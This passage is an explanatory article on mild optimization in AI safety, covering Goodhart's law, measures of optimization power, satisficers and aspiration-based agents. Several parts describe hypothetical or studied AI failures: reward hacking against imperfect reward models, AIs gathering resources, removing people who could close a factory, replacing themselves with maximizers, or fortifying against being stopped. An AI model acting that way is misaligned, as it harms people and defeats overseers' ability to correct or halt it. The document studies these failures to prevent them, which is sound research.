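# Mild optimization in AI safety: definitions, and whether committees of agents qualify

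## What mild optimization means and why it was proposed

Mild optimization is a proposed property of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A mild optimizer achieves its goal well enough without pursuing it as hard as it can. The usual illustration comes from *Mild optimization*, an entry that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the online encyclopedia Arbital. Someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and stops, whereas a less restrained AI might fill the galaxies with pink cars, or keep working on the one car to improve its score at the twentieth decimal place.

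Filling galaxies with cars follows from the textbook description of a rational agent. Such an agent has a utility function, U, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Because actions have uncertain results, the agent rates each action by its expected utility, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given the action.

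$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

A maximizer is an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose its utility function equals 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a plan is then the probability that the plan leaves at least one car pink. The maximizer picks the plan with the highest probability, even if another plan's probability is only slightly lower.

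This is alarming because the system's stated objective, U, seldom captures everything the designers care about. Nobody knows how to write down the designers' true value, V, in full, so they give the system U as a proxy. In the car example, U might depend on a camera's output, and a white car under pink light looks pink on camera.

### Goodhart's law

Economists recognized the problem with proxies long before AI researchers did. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which rewarded them for writing more lines whether or not the software improved. Yudkowsky's entry *Goodhart's Curse* applies the law to AI and adds a statistical point: a search for the highest score is unavoidably also a search for the largest upward error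 in the score.

The entry includes a small example. Five options are really worth $10 each, and their scores are off by a typical $2 (the standard deviation of the error). Five other options are really worth −$20 each, and their scores are off by a typical $100. The errors follow a bell curve and average out to zero, so no score is biased. Now suppose a buyer draws some of the ten options at random and takes whichever has the highest score. Working out the averages from those figures gives:

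| Options compared | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$5 | −$5 |
| 2 | $31 | −$3 |
| 5 | $65 | −$10 |
| 10 | $99 | −$17 |

Comparing two options helps a little. After that, every further option raises the winning score and lowers what the buyer actually gets, because a wider search is likelier to turn up a bad option with a big lucky error. With all ten in play, one of the bad five wins about nine times in ten. (Even the best row loses money, so this buyer would do better still to stay at home.)

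The example depends on the bad options having much noisier scores than the good ones. If all ten scores were equally noisy, picking the highest would still be the best policy, and stronger selection would keep helping. *Goodhart's Curse* acknowledges that nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions for the effect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) partly answers this by placing the dividing line in the tails of the distributions, meaning how often extreme values occur. Where extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, more optimization keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common than extreme true values, more optimization first becomes useless and then does harm. The case for mildness is therefore conditional, and a designer who does not know how the proxy's errors behave at the top of the scale cannot tell whether more optimization will help.

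There is some direct evidence from language models. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance on a stronger, gold-standard one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training, but the correlation breaks down once training pushes the model toward unfamiliar kinds of output, where superficial features dominate the score.

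Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more general argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They model a designer whose true reward is too complex to codify and an agent that maximizes a proxy for it that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable maximizer tends to produce catastrophe. They give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid stays as it is. If it acts at random, it will hardly get a change accepted, let alone cause a disaster. Only a very competent agent can do great damage. They also show that limiting capability by the right amount both averts catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes, which is the same hump as in the buyer's table.

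The result from Marklund and colleagues is about as close as the literature comes to a proof that less optimization can be better, but they limit the agent's capability. With mild optimization, the more ambitious hope is that a system asked to paint one car would paint only that car, even if it were capable of doing far more.

### Where the idea came from

The idea developed in work on AI systems with limited tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had distinguished a "genie", which carries out orders one at a time, from a "sovereign", which acts on its own to pursue long-term goals. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to build safely. A genie can ask its user questions before and during a task. It needs only enough power for its current task, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. Explaining to a machine what counts as a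 safe cure for cancer is hard, but it may be simpler than explaining all of human values.

These advantages disappear if the genie treats each order as something to maximize. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) therefore lists mild optimization as a problem to solve, alongside low impact and several others. The same year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) made it one of eight research topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment. In one of the paper's examples, an AI told to make paperclips makes as many as physics allows. In another, an AI told to make only 1,000 uses every resource it has to make sure that there really are 1,000 and that its sensors have no faults. Giving the second AI a smaller number would not help, because the problem is how hard it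 tries.

Taylor and colleagues observed that many AI systems at the time were mild by default because they were weak, and that this would become harder to rely on as systems improved. They also found some deliberate mildness in ordinary engineering. Game designers limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent searches so that people can enjoy playing it. Machine learning engineers stop training early so that a model does not fit its training data too closely. Neither practice generalizes easily. Penalizing a system for optimizing too hard requires measuring how hard it optimizes, and in 2016 nobody had a settled way to do that.

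Earlier drafts of Yudkowsky's entry used the name "soft optimization", which is still common, and the entry lists about a dozen other candidates, including "minimum viable solution", "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation". The concept is older than any of these names. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2011 that satisficers, agents that accept any option above a set threshold, would tend to turn into maximizers. In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options in a trusted distribution.

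Safer designs in general can reduce performance, as Google DeepMind notes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), and developers who want systems that are both capable and safe will have to weigh one against the other. Supporters of mild optimization accept this tradeoff. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) grants that randomizing an agent's choices makes it less useful, and proposes setting the amount of optimization by how reliable the proxy is, so that a designer gives up only as much usefulness as the proxy's flaws require. A poor proxy would then allow very little optimization, and Gillen expects people to feel tempted to bypass the limit.

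### Low impact and limited tasks

People often confuse mildness with low impact. A low-impact system avoids large side effects of every kind, so its designers don't have to list the bad ones in advance. The usual method is to penalize the difference between the world in which the system acts and the world in which it does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, explain that low impact is hard to define because no obvious formula captures people's intuitive idea of a small change.

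Even if someone found a passable formula for measuring side effects, a maximizer told to paint one car pink and minimize side effects would push that measure as low as it could. People who saw a pink car would talk about it, which they wouldn't have done if the AI had done nothing, so the AI would have a reason to keep them from seeing the car. The entry *Low impact* gives more extreme examples. An AI could freeze matter in place to prevent change, or spread across the galaxies to keep everything in them on the course it would have taken anyway. These actions would have enormous effects, even though the AI was instructed to have as little effect as possible. A mild optimizer with the same flawed formula would stop once the measured side effects were fairly low, so it would be less likely to find the flaw.

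Limiting the task does not make a system mild either. "Paint one car pink by noon" is limited in space and time, and a second pink car adds nothing under the 0-or-1 utility function above. But a maximizer can still raise its expected utility by making it more certain that one car is pink. That probability never quite reaches 1, because a camera can malfunction and paint can peel. A maximizer would choose a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success over one with a 0.999 chance, however much extra effort it took, because the utility function doesn't count effort. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars made it very slightly more probable that at least one car was pink, a maximizer would do it.

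Arbital uses the word "task" only for goals that a system can fulfil completely with bounded effort, and the 0-or-1 goal fails that stricter standard. A rule that accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success does better, because an AI that follows it can paint the car and stop. But the rule only permits mild optimization and doesn't require it, since it also accepts the plan to fill the galaxy with pink cars, which easily meets the 95 percent threshold.

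Mildness alone is also not enough, because an AI that is not trying very hard might still find an easy plan with enormous consequences, such as using paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves and never stop. *Mild optimization* therefore treats the three properties as complements. An AI is much more likely to just paint the car if it has a small and clearly achievable goal, a penalty on side effects, and no drive to perfect either one.

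### Five meanings of "mild"

"Not trying so hard" is an intuition, and researchers have tried to make it exact in at least five ways.

Some definitions use a steering criterion, under which a system is mild if it moves outcomes toward the target by no more than a set number of bits, where each bit halves the range of possibilities. Under the sufficiency criterion, a system is mild if there is a level of success at which it gains nothing by trying harder, such as one car that is pink enough with high enough probability. Under the behaviour criterion, a system is mild if its actions stay statistically close to those of a trusted source, such as an ordinary human painter. The effort criterion limits how much search or computation goes into choosing an action, as in the computer games. Under the stability criterion, a system is mild only if it does not create, or turn into, something that optimizes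 hard. *Mild optimization* treats this as the central difficulty. Building a second AI to do the painting may be the easiest way to get a car painted, and if the second AI is a maximizer, the first AI's laziness gives no protection.

An AI can be mild by one criterion and not by another. An AI that deliberates for a second and then releases self-replicating pink paint has used almost no effort but has steered the world a very long way. One that spends a year of computation finding the most ordinary way to paint a car has used a lot of effort and steered the world very little. Calling either of them mild without further explanation tells a listener very little.

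Each painter so far has been a single agent. One proposal on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of this discussion, instead describes a committee in which a planner's plans can be vetoed by either of two other members. Every member may optimize as hard as it can for its own goal, so the committee seems to fail the effort criterion. But the members might restrain one another enough that the committee as a whole paints one car and stops. Can a system made of several hard optimizers be mild as a whole, and would it stay mild as its members became more capable?

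## Measuring how far a system steers outcomes toward a target

The steering criterion sets a limit in bits, so applying it requires a way to count them. The best-known method comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post that rates a system by how small a target it hits among all possible outcomes. The method requires only a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from best to worst without quantifying how much better one is than another.

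If the number of outcomes is finite, we can count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached, then divide by the total number of outcomes. This fraction is the chance that an outcome picked at random would do at least as well. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the number of bits of optimization.

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

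In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) give the example of a system that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a fraction of 1/4, so the system has exerted 2 bits of optimisation. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. A one-in-a-million result scores about 19.9 bits.

Counting treats all outcomes as equally likely, which leads to silly results. One reader of the post imagined a list with a single outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a zillion outcomes in which they break in various ways. Anything that ranked the ordinary outcome first would earn an enormous score for a world that had simply carried on. The usual remedy is a default distribution, p, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did not act. The score then depends on the default probability of doing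 at least as well:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)$$

The sum runs over every outcome y that ranks at least as high as x. Two bits now means that a result at least this good had a one-in-four chance without the system. Another reader described a robot that tidies a room. Left alone, the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, a tidy room counts as 11 bits.

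Actions have uncertain results, so the score of an action is an average. If p<sub>a</sub> is the distribution of outcomes when the system takes action a, then:

$$OP(a) = \sum_{x} p_a(x)\, OP(x)$$

A robot that tidies the room nine times in ten, and otherwise leaves it untidy, scores 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.9 bits on average.

### Why utilities are hard to include

The formula uses only the ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a system reaches the second best of three equally likely outcomes. The system scores 0.58 bits whether that outcome is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst, though it seems to deserve more credit in the first case.

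Utilities represent how far apart outcomes are in value, but their zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes but rank days from coldest to hottest in the same order. A measure of optimization that depends on the zero or the unit therefore partly reflects the choice of scale.

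In 2012 Alex Altair tentatively proposed a measure based on the growth rate of expected utility relative to its current size. This measure changes if a constant is added to every utility, even though the agent still wants the same things. For example, a rise from 10 to 11 is a 10 percent improvement, but if 990 is added to every utility, the same rise goes from 1,000 to 1,001, an improvement of 0.1 percent.

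MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to fix the zero by measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome. Their score depends on how much of the default expected utility, above that minimum, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached:

$$OP(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{U(y) \ge U(x)} p(y)\,\bigl(U(y) - U_{\min}\bigr)}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,\bigl(U(y) - U_{\min}\bigr)}$$

Shifting or rescaling the utilities no longer changes the score, but the score now depends on outcomes that never happen. The two authors point out that anyone can make the score as low as they like by adding an imaginary outcome with zero probability and a hugely negative utility.

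The formula does have this weakness, but a worked example gives a different result from theirs. With three equally likely outcomes that have utilities of 0, 5 and 10, reaching the best one scores 0.58 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to 1.58 bits. The score approaches that of the plain ranking formula rather than falling toward zero, so the impossible outcome removes the information about distances that the new formula was meant to add.

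A different route goes through data compression. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth describes optimizing a system as making its state easier to describe in a particular code. An efficient code gives short descriptions to the outcomes that some model treats as likely. Wentworth turns a utility function into such a model by assigning each outcome a probability m(x) proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. The description of x then takes this many bits:

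$$-\log_2 m(x) = -U(x) + \text{constant}$$

Maximizing expected utility is therefore the same as minimizing the expected length of the description. As MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out, this equivalence adds no new unit of measurement, because one extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit. Doubling all the utilities leaves the agent's choices unchanged but doubles the extra optimization it seems to exert.

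### Six requirements and what they imply

In a follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), the same authors wrote down what they wanted from a measure. Its inputs are the default distribution, the distribution after the action, and the utility function. They set six formal requirements:

1. **Continuity.** The score varies continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
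2. **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. **Invariance under translation.** Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores 0.
5. **Strict monotonicity.** An action with higher expected utility always has a higher score.
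6. **Convex-linearity.** If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score of the toss is the average of their scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

They added an informal seventh, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". The six formal requirements turn out to leave very little room for it. Convex-linearity means that the score of an action must be an average of scores for single outcomes. Strict monotonicity means that these outcome scores must rank all gambles exactly as the utilities do, and by a classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, only the utilities themselves can do that, up to a choice of zero and scale. The fourth requirement then fixes the zero at the default level. An example of what remains is:

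$$OP = \frac{E_{p_a}[U] - E_{p}[U]}{U(x_1) - U(x_2)}$$

This measure is the gain in expected utility divided by the utility gap between a better reference outcome, x<sub>1</sub>, and a worse one, x<sub>2</sub>. It requires no theory of optimization. The paper calls the result an impossibility, although strictly the problem arises only if the measure must also be interesting. According to the paper, a subtler choice of scale might still produce a useful measure, but the result is moderately strong evidence against one.

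Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the others. One proof in *Optimisation Measures* uses three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. A plan that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A plan that tosses a fair coin between the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits. This is acceptable if optimization is only about moving up a ranking, as Altair later argued. It is more of a problem for a designer who wants to cap the score, because the cap would restrict the coin toss's good outcome more than the guaranteed middle outcome, even though the guaranteed plan has the higher expected utility.

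Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the field, suggested giving up convex-linearity. Garrabrant's measure starts from a notion of disturbance, meaning how much an action changes the world regardless of anybody's goals. The authors use KL divergence for this, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

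It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and swapping P and Q generally changes the answer. The amount of optimization is then the least disturbance that would have done at least as well as the action did:

$$OP(a) = \min_{p' :\; E_{p'}[U] \,\ge\, E_{p_a}[U]} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, p')$$

If a system changes the world drastically to achieve a modest result, the measure counts only that result. The formula covers improvements, and a companion term covers actions that lower expected utility. Together they meet the other five requirements.

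### Putting a limit on the bits

Given a target, a default distribution and a budget of B bits, a system is mild under the steering criterion if its score is at most B. The criterion does not depend on the system's internal workings, so the same test can be applied to a committee as a whole without examining its members.

Suppose the target is for a particular car to be pink, and there is a 0.01 chance that its owner will repaint it pink even if the system does nothing. With the same 0-or-1 utility function as before, Garrabrant's measure depends only on this default chance and on q, the chance that the car ends up pink when the system acts.

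The order of the two distributions matters a great deal here. *Optimisation Measures* puts the default distribution first. Putting it second gives:

$$q \log_2 \frac{q}{0.01} + (1-q) \log_2 \frac{1-q}{0.99}$$

This version is attractive because it assigns guaranteed success exactly log₂(100) bits, as Yudkowsky's measure does. The posts contain no such example, and the following figures are an original calculation from the formulas.

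| Chance that the car ends up pink | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's, default second | Garrabrant's, default first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (system does nothing) | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4.98 | 4.18 | 1.90 |
| 0.9999 | 6.6432 | 6.642 | 13.07 |
| 1 | 6.6439 | 6.644 | infinite |

With the default as the second argument, raising the target's probability from 0.75 to 0.9999 adds about 2.5 bits, while raising it from 0.9999 to certainty adds only about 0.002, even though a maximizer might consume everything within reach to achieve it. A designer who wanted to allow the first step and forbid the second would have to set the limit to within 0.002 bits. Nobody knows default probabilities that precisely. If the owner's chance of repainting the car were 0.0101 instead of 0.01, the score for certainty would change by about 0.014 bits, seven times that gap. And since no plan can score above 6.644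 bits, a limit of 7 bits would not restrict the system at all.

With the default first, as in the published formula, the result is reversed. Failure had a default probability of 0.99, and in this ordering the measure grows large when a likely event becomes almost impossible. Each tenfold cut in the remaining chance of failure adds about 3.3 bits, with no upper bound, so any finite limit rules out certain success. A limit of 5 bits would hold the system to a success rate of about 97 percent.

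A budget in bits limits how reliably a system reaches its target, not how much damage it does in the process, so it is a poor remedy for perfectionism. If a car painter's simplest plan, using one tin of paint and one afternoon, works 99.9 percent of the time, it scores 9.8 bits. To stay within a 5-bit budget, the painter would have to botch roughly one car in 35 on purpose. A system that reached 97 percent by destroying the neighbourhood would be within the same budget.

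In this example, both versions give the same score to every plan with the same chance of success, because the formula uses the least disturbance that would do as well. A plan to turn the galaxy into pink cars is scored only on the least disturbance needed to make one pink car with equal confidence. Penalizing the actual disturbance would give the galaxy plan a worse score, but this is in effect a penalty on side effects, with all the difficulties of defining low impact. Another option, which leads to quantilizers, is to apply KL divergence to the system's actions instead of their outcomes.

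Bits also don't measure the stakes of an outcome. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, forcing it into either one takes a single bit, whereas tidying the room took 11. A limit on bits that is high enough to allow tidying the room would therefore also allow destroying the world.

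A budget can also be too strict. If a useful outcome, such as a cure for a stubborn disease, has a one-in-a-million chance of happening by default, a 10-bit limit on KL divergence, with the default distribution as the second argument, would let the system succeed only about 55 percent of the time.

The steering criterion works much better for open-ended goals. Suppose a system's goal is to produce as many pink cars as possible, and the default chance of at least n pink cars is 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. Under Yudkowsky's measure, an outcome with ten pink cars scores 10 bits and one with a thousand scores 1,000, so a 10-bit limit on the outcome would stop the system at ten cars. The limit restrains ambition here because more ambitious outcomes are rarer. If the goal is just to have one pink car, the system can only make that outcome more certain, and the bits measure certainty badly.

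### Choosing the default distribution

Every score so far depends on a default distribution, and several readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected to this. One argued that finding the right default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, so it should score higher there. But to calculate how much higher, we must already know how likely tacos are in each place when nobody is trying to get one, which is close to what the measure was supposed to be used to find out.

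The score also depends heavily on the reference point. Any car is extremely improbable compared with a random arrangement of matter, and painting it pink adds relatively little to the score. If the baseline is instead what the car's owner was going to do this week, a pink car scores a few bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* notes that people similarly tend to measure from their own level of intelligence. A solution that is obvious to humans doesn't seem improbable to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. Yudkowsky thought this partly explained why people kept saying that AI had made no progress.

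A more philosophical objection is that probabilities describe what somebody knows, so an observer who knew everything would find nothing surprising and might conclude that nothing was ever an optimizer. The tidying robot example was a reply to this objection. Its score of 11 bits comes from comparing the actual room with a room without the robot. Learning more about the robot doesn't shrink that difference, and greater certainty that the room would have stayed untidy raises the score. Someone who distrusts the hypothetical room could instead set up the same mess in two rooms, put the robot in one, and compare them.

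This reply seems good enough for a robot in a room, but it is less reassuring for a very capable AI, since there is only one world to put it in. People also adjust to a system once they have it. If the car's owner stops planning to repaint because the AI will do it, what would have happened without the AI differs from what would happen if the AI stopped today, and the score depends on which one the designer meant.

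Yudkowsky has since moved toward accepting that the observer has a role in defining optimization. The December 2024 version of *Optimization*, a reference page on LessWrong, described optimization as a process that systematically finds better solutions than before. Yudkowsky's May 2026 revision describes it as a viewpoint that people take on a process when assuming a target makes the result easier to predict. Someone playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win. An observer can predict where a ball rolling down a complicated mountain will get stuck by following the local slopes, but would get the wrong answer by assuming that the ball's target is the bottom. Stockfish is therefore more of an optimizer than the ball.

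This is a persuasive account of what people mean by the word, but it is hard to base a safety limit on it in practice, because two inspectors with different knowledge could give the same system different scores and both be right. A designer would have to specify the default distribution in advance and defend that choice.

The target must also be fixed in advance. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance, so anyone who declares afterwards that the string was the goal can credit the coin with 30 bits. *Defining optimization* lists such after-the-fact targets among the hard cases that a good definition has to handle. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed assuming a mind only when describing its goal and power makes the total description of events shorter, which it doesn't for the coin. The target is known if a system's designers wrote down its objective, but if the system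 picked up its goals in training, inspectors would have to infer the target before they could count any bits.

### How hard an outcome was to reach

Another reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both presses take the same effort. A reader of *Optimisation Measures* gave an example in which the easier action scores higher. For someone who wants money, a menial job might pay better than successfully robbing a person at gunpoint, and requirements four and five would then give the job the higher score.

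One reply to the robbery case was that perhaps only useful optimization should earn credit. If a robber neither enjoys robbery nor makes much money from it, their skill isn't a very impressive way of getting what they want. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint in 2008 by separating the size of the target from the effort of finding it. The effort depends on who is searching, so a problem that defeats one mind may be trivial for another. A later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* called the two quantities power and effort, where power is what other people observe, regardless of how the search works inside.

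Ignoring effort is partly an advantage when the measure is used to limit steering, because a button that remakes the world is dangerous however easy it is to press. The measure also reflects effort indirectly to some extent, as a participant in the 2012 LessWrong discussion *How to measure optimisation power* pointed out. An AI with limited time that spent all of it calculating would accomplish nothing and so receive a low score.

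The effort behind a result can also be invisible when a system acts. In *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, Raymond Douglas (May 2026) distinguishes systems that predict how to get a result from systems that selection has shaped until they get it. A hacker breaks into a computer by predicting what will work. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection, as a great many other bacteria die. Someone who overlooks the selection will underestimate how much search went into the result. A measure based on outcomes avoids that mistake because it treats the hacker and the bacteria alike.

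Douglas adds, however, that products of selection tend to generalize poorly to unfamiliar conditions, while predictive systems keep heading for their goal. Two systems with the same score in a test could therefore score very differently elsewhere, so a designer who measured 5 bits in the laboratory would want to know which kind of system produced them.

There is one rigorous link between results and what goes on inside the system. It comes from control theory, in a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. It concerns entropy, a measure in bits of how uncertain the state of the world is. Let ΔH be the amount by which a controller reduces that uncertainty. Then:

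$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X; A)$$

ΔH<sub>blind</sub> is the largest entropy reduction that any controller could achieve without information about the initial state, X. I(X; A) is the mutual information between X and the controller's action, A, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Each bit of reduction beyond ΔH<sub>blind</sub> requires at least one bit of information about X.

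In one example game, a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings, and a player then enters a string. If the two match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise, it prints the string it picked. The player wants the printed string to be as predictable as possible. The computer's pick has 5 bits of uncertainty. A player who sees none of its digits can reduce the uncertainty of the printed string to 4.94 bits, one who sees the first digit can reduce it to 4.85 bits, and one who sees all five can match the string every time, which reduces it to zero.

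For mild optimization, this suggests limiting how far a system can steer by limiting what it observes. The bound is loose because some large effects need no observation. Earplugs block a lot of noise without measuring it, and a system could release self-replicating paint with every sensor switched off. Entropy also doesn't measure whether outcomes meet a goal, so a world that is certain to go badly has low entropy too.

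### Targets and basins of attraction

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without using a default distribution. The definition starts with a configuration space, the set of all states a physical system could be in. An optimizing system tends to move from any point in a large region of this space, the basin of attraction, into a smaller region, the target configuration set, even if something disturbs it along the way.

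Flint's example from computing is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends up at about 1.414. Similarly, builders with a blueprint will rebuild a wall that someone knocks down overnight. Billiard balls don't qualify, because nudging one in mid-roll changes where the balls come to rest.

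Yudkowsky considers how improbable the final state is, while Flint considers how well the system recovers from interference. The difference matters for a puzzle Daniel Filan had raised about bottle caps. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, a very small part of the space they could otherwise occupy, so some definitions count the cap as an optimizer. Flint's doesn't, because the water starts in the target set and merely stays there, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out.

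Flint also declines to say which part of a system does the optimizing. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it would be odd to call the liver a money-maker. This approach suits a committee, whose overall effect may have little to do with what any one member wants.

The sizes of the two regions are hard to compare in infinite spaces. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* illustrates this with the square-root program. The program may converge to a small interval around the answer, but that interval contains as many numbers as the whole positive number line from which the program started. Calling one region smaller requires some way of weighing regions. A default distribution is one such way, so comparing sizes tends to reintroduce the default distribution that Flint left out.

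Readers discussing the essay suggested that mild optimization could mean aiming at a larger target set. A maximizer's target set contains only the configurations with the highest proxy score. A milder system's target set would contain every configuration that is good enough, and the system would pick one at random. With a wider target, the system has less reason to seek out the strange configurations where a flawed proxy peaks.

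The result then depends heavily on how the system picks an arrangement. Flint remarks that almost all possible arrangements of the atoms in a patch of ground are a hazy gas. Almost all of the arrangements that include a pink car are also gas apart from the car. A system that chose uniformly among these would almost certainly leave one pink car in a cloud of gas where the street used to be. Weighting the arrangements by their default probabilities would make an ordinary street much more likely, but it would require a default distribution after all.

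Unlike the measure in bits, Flint's definition can distinguish two plans with the same chance of success. Flint compares a ball rolling into a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. Both balls arrive if the slope is clear, but only the robot's ball arrives if there is a barrier in the way. Similarly, a painter with one tin of paint and a machine that has fortified the garage might both have a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car if nobody interferes. If somebody tries to stop them, the painter gives up, while the machine is harder to stop because it has fortified the garage.

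Useful work requires some persistence. A painter who stopped at the first drip would not finish the car. Flint describes a system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it can absorb and how large they can be, without combining these into a single number. A designer could list the disturbances that should stop the system, such as someone pressing the off switch or the owner changing their mind, and test whether they do.

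## Aiming for enough: satisficers and target ranges

A limit on bits restrains a system that would otherwise pursue its goal further. The sufficiency criterion instead builds the limit into the goal by setting a level of success at which the system gains nothing by trying harder. Most errands have such a level. For example, someone who goes out for milk doesn't go back for more once they've brought it home.

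The economist Herbert Simon named this kind of choice "satisficing" in the 1950s. He was describing people and firms, which rarely have the time or information to find the best option and so settle for one that is good enough. An AI satisficer would instead be designed to settle for an option that meets a set threshold. Whether this makes it mild depends on what the threshold applies to and whether there is also an upper limit.

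### A goal with a ceiling

The simplest approach is to cap the utility function, as the car painter's 0-or-1 goal does. The cap limits the utility of any outcome, but a maximizer still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance.

Suppose that every time the painter inspects the car and touches up the paint, the remaining chance of failure halves. After n inspections, the expected utility is:

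$$EU(n) = 1 - 2^{-n}$$

Ten inspections leave about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, and twenty leave about 1 in a million. The twenty-first lowers that chance by about 1 in 2 million. The maximizer carries it out anyway and never stops inspecting, because inspections have no downside for it.

A designer could subtract utility for effort. If the penalty is 0.001 units per inspection, the painter stops after the ninth, since the tenth would add slightly less than that. But this requires a good measure of effort, and the maximizer would then have a reason to find plans that score low on that measure.

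Capping an AI's goal doesn't determine whether the AI will be harmless. If it has to make a billion paperclips, the surest way might be to run an ordinary factory well. But it might also conclude that people could close the factory, and that it would be more likely to succeed if there were no people.

### A threshold for plans

The next version applies the threshold to plans. The set of acceptable actions is:

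$$A = \{a : EU(a) \ge 0.95\}$$

A painter that follows this rule meets the sufficiency criterion as stated. If one tin of paint gives it a 0.97 chance of a pink car, it gains nothing by raising that chance to 0.99999999.

It also loses nothing by doing so, which is why the rule permits the galaxy of pink cars as well as the tin. The satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how it picks from the set, which the definition doesn't specify. If it considers simple plans first, it will probably use the tin. If its search sorts plans by score and returns the top one, which is a natural way to write a search, it behaves exactly like a maximizer.

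The threshold can also be too close to the best available score. On a hard task where no plan scores above 0.951, a threshold of 0.95 leaves only nearly optimal plans, and these may exploit some flaw in the proxy. A satisficer may also accept plans to gather power or to replace itself with a maximizer.

### Targets with two sides

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a largely volunteer project that designs agents whose goals have both a lower and an upper limit. The team calls such a goal an aspiration. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) describe the main algorithm and prove that it works.

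The user chooses something to measure, such as the number of pink cars. This measure is not a utility function, because more is not assumed to be better. Each step adds an amount to a running total, and the agent must make the expected total equal a target or fall within a range. The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of its environment, and that the environment has a finite number of states and never returns to an earlier one.

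The agent begins by working backwards from the end of the task. For each state s, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve, V<sub>min</sub>(s) and V<sub>max</sub>(s), and for each action a in that state, the corresponding limits Q<sub>min</sub>(s, a) and Q<sub>max</sub>(s, a). A target is achievable if it lies between V<sub>min</sub> and V<sub>max</sub> for the starting state.

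A simple but terrible way for an agent to hit any achievable target on average is to toss a suitably weighted coin and then either maximize or minimize the total. The SatisfIA team gives the example of an AI tasked with returning the global temperature to its pre-industrial level, which might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

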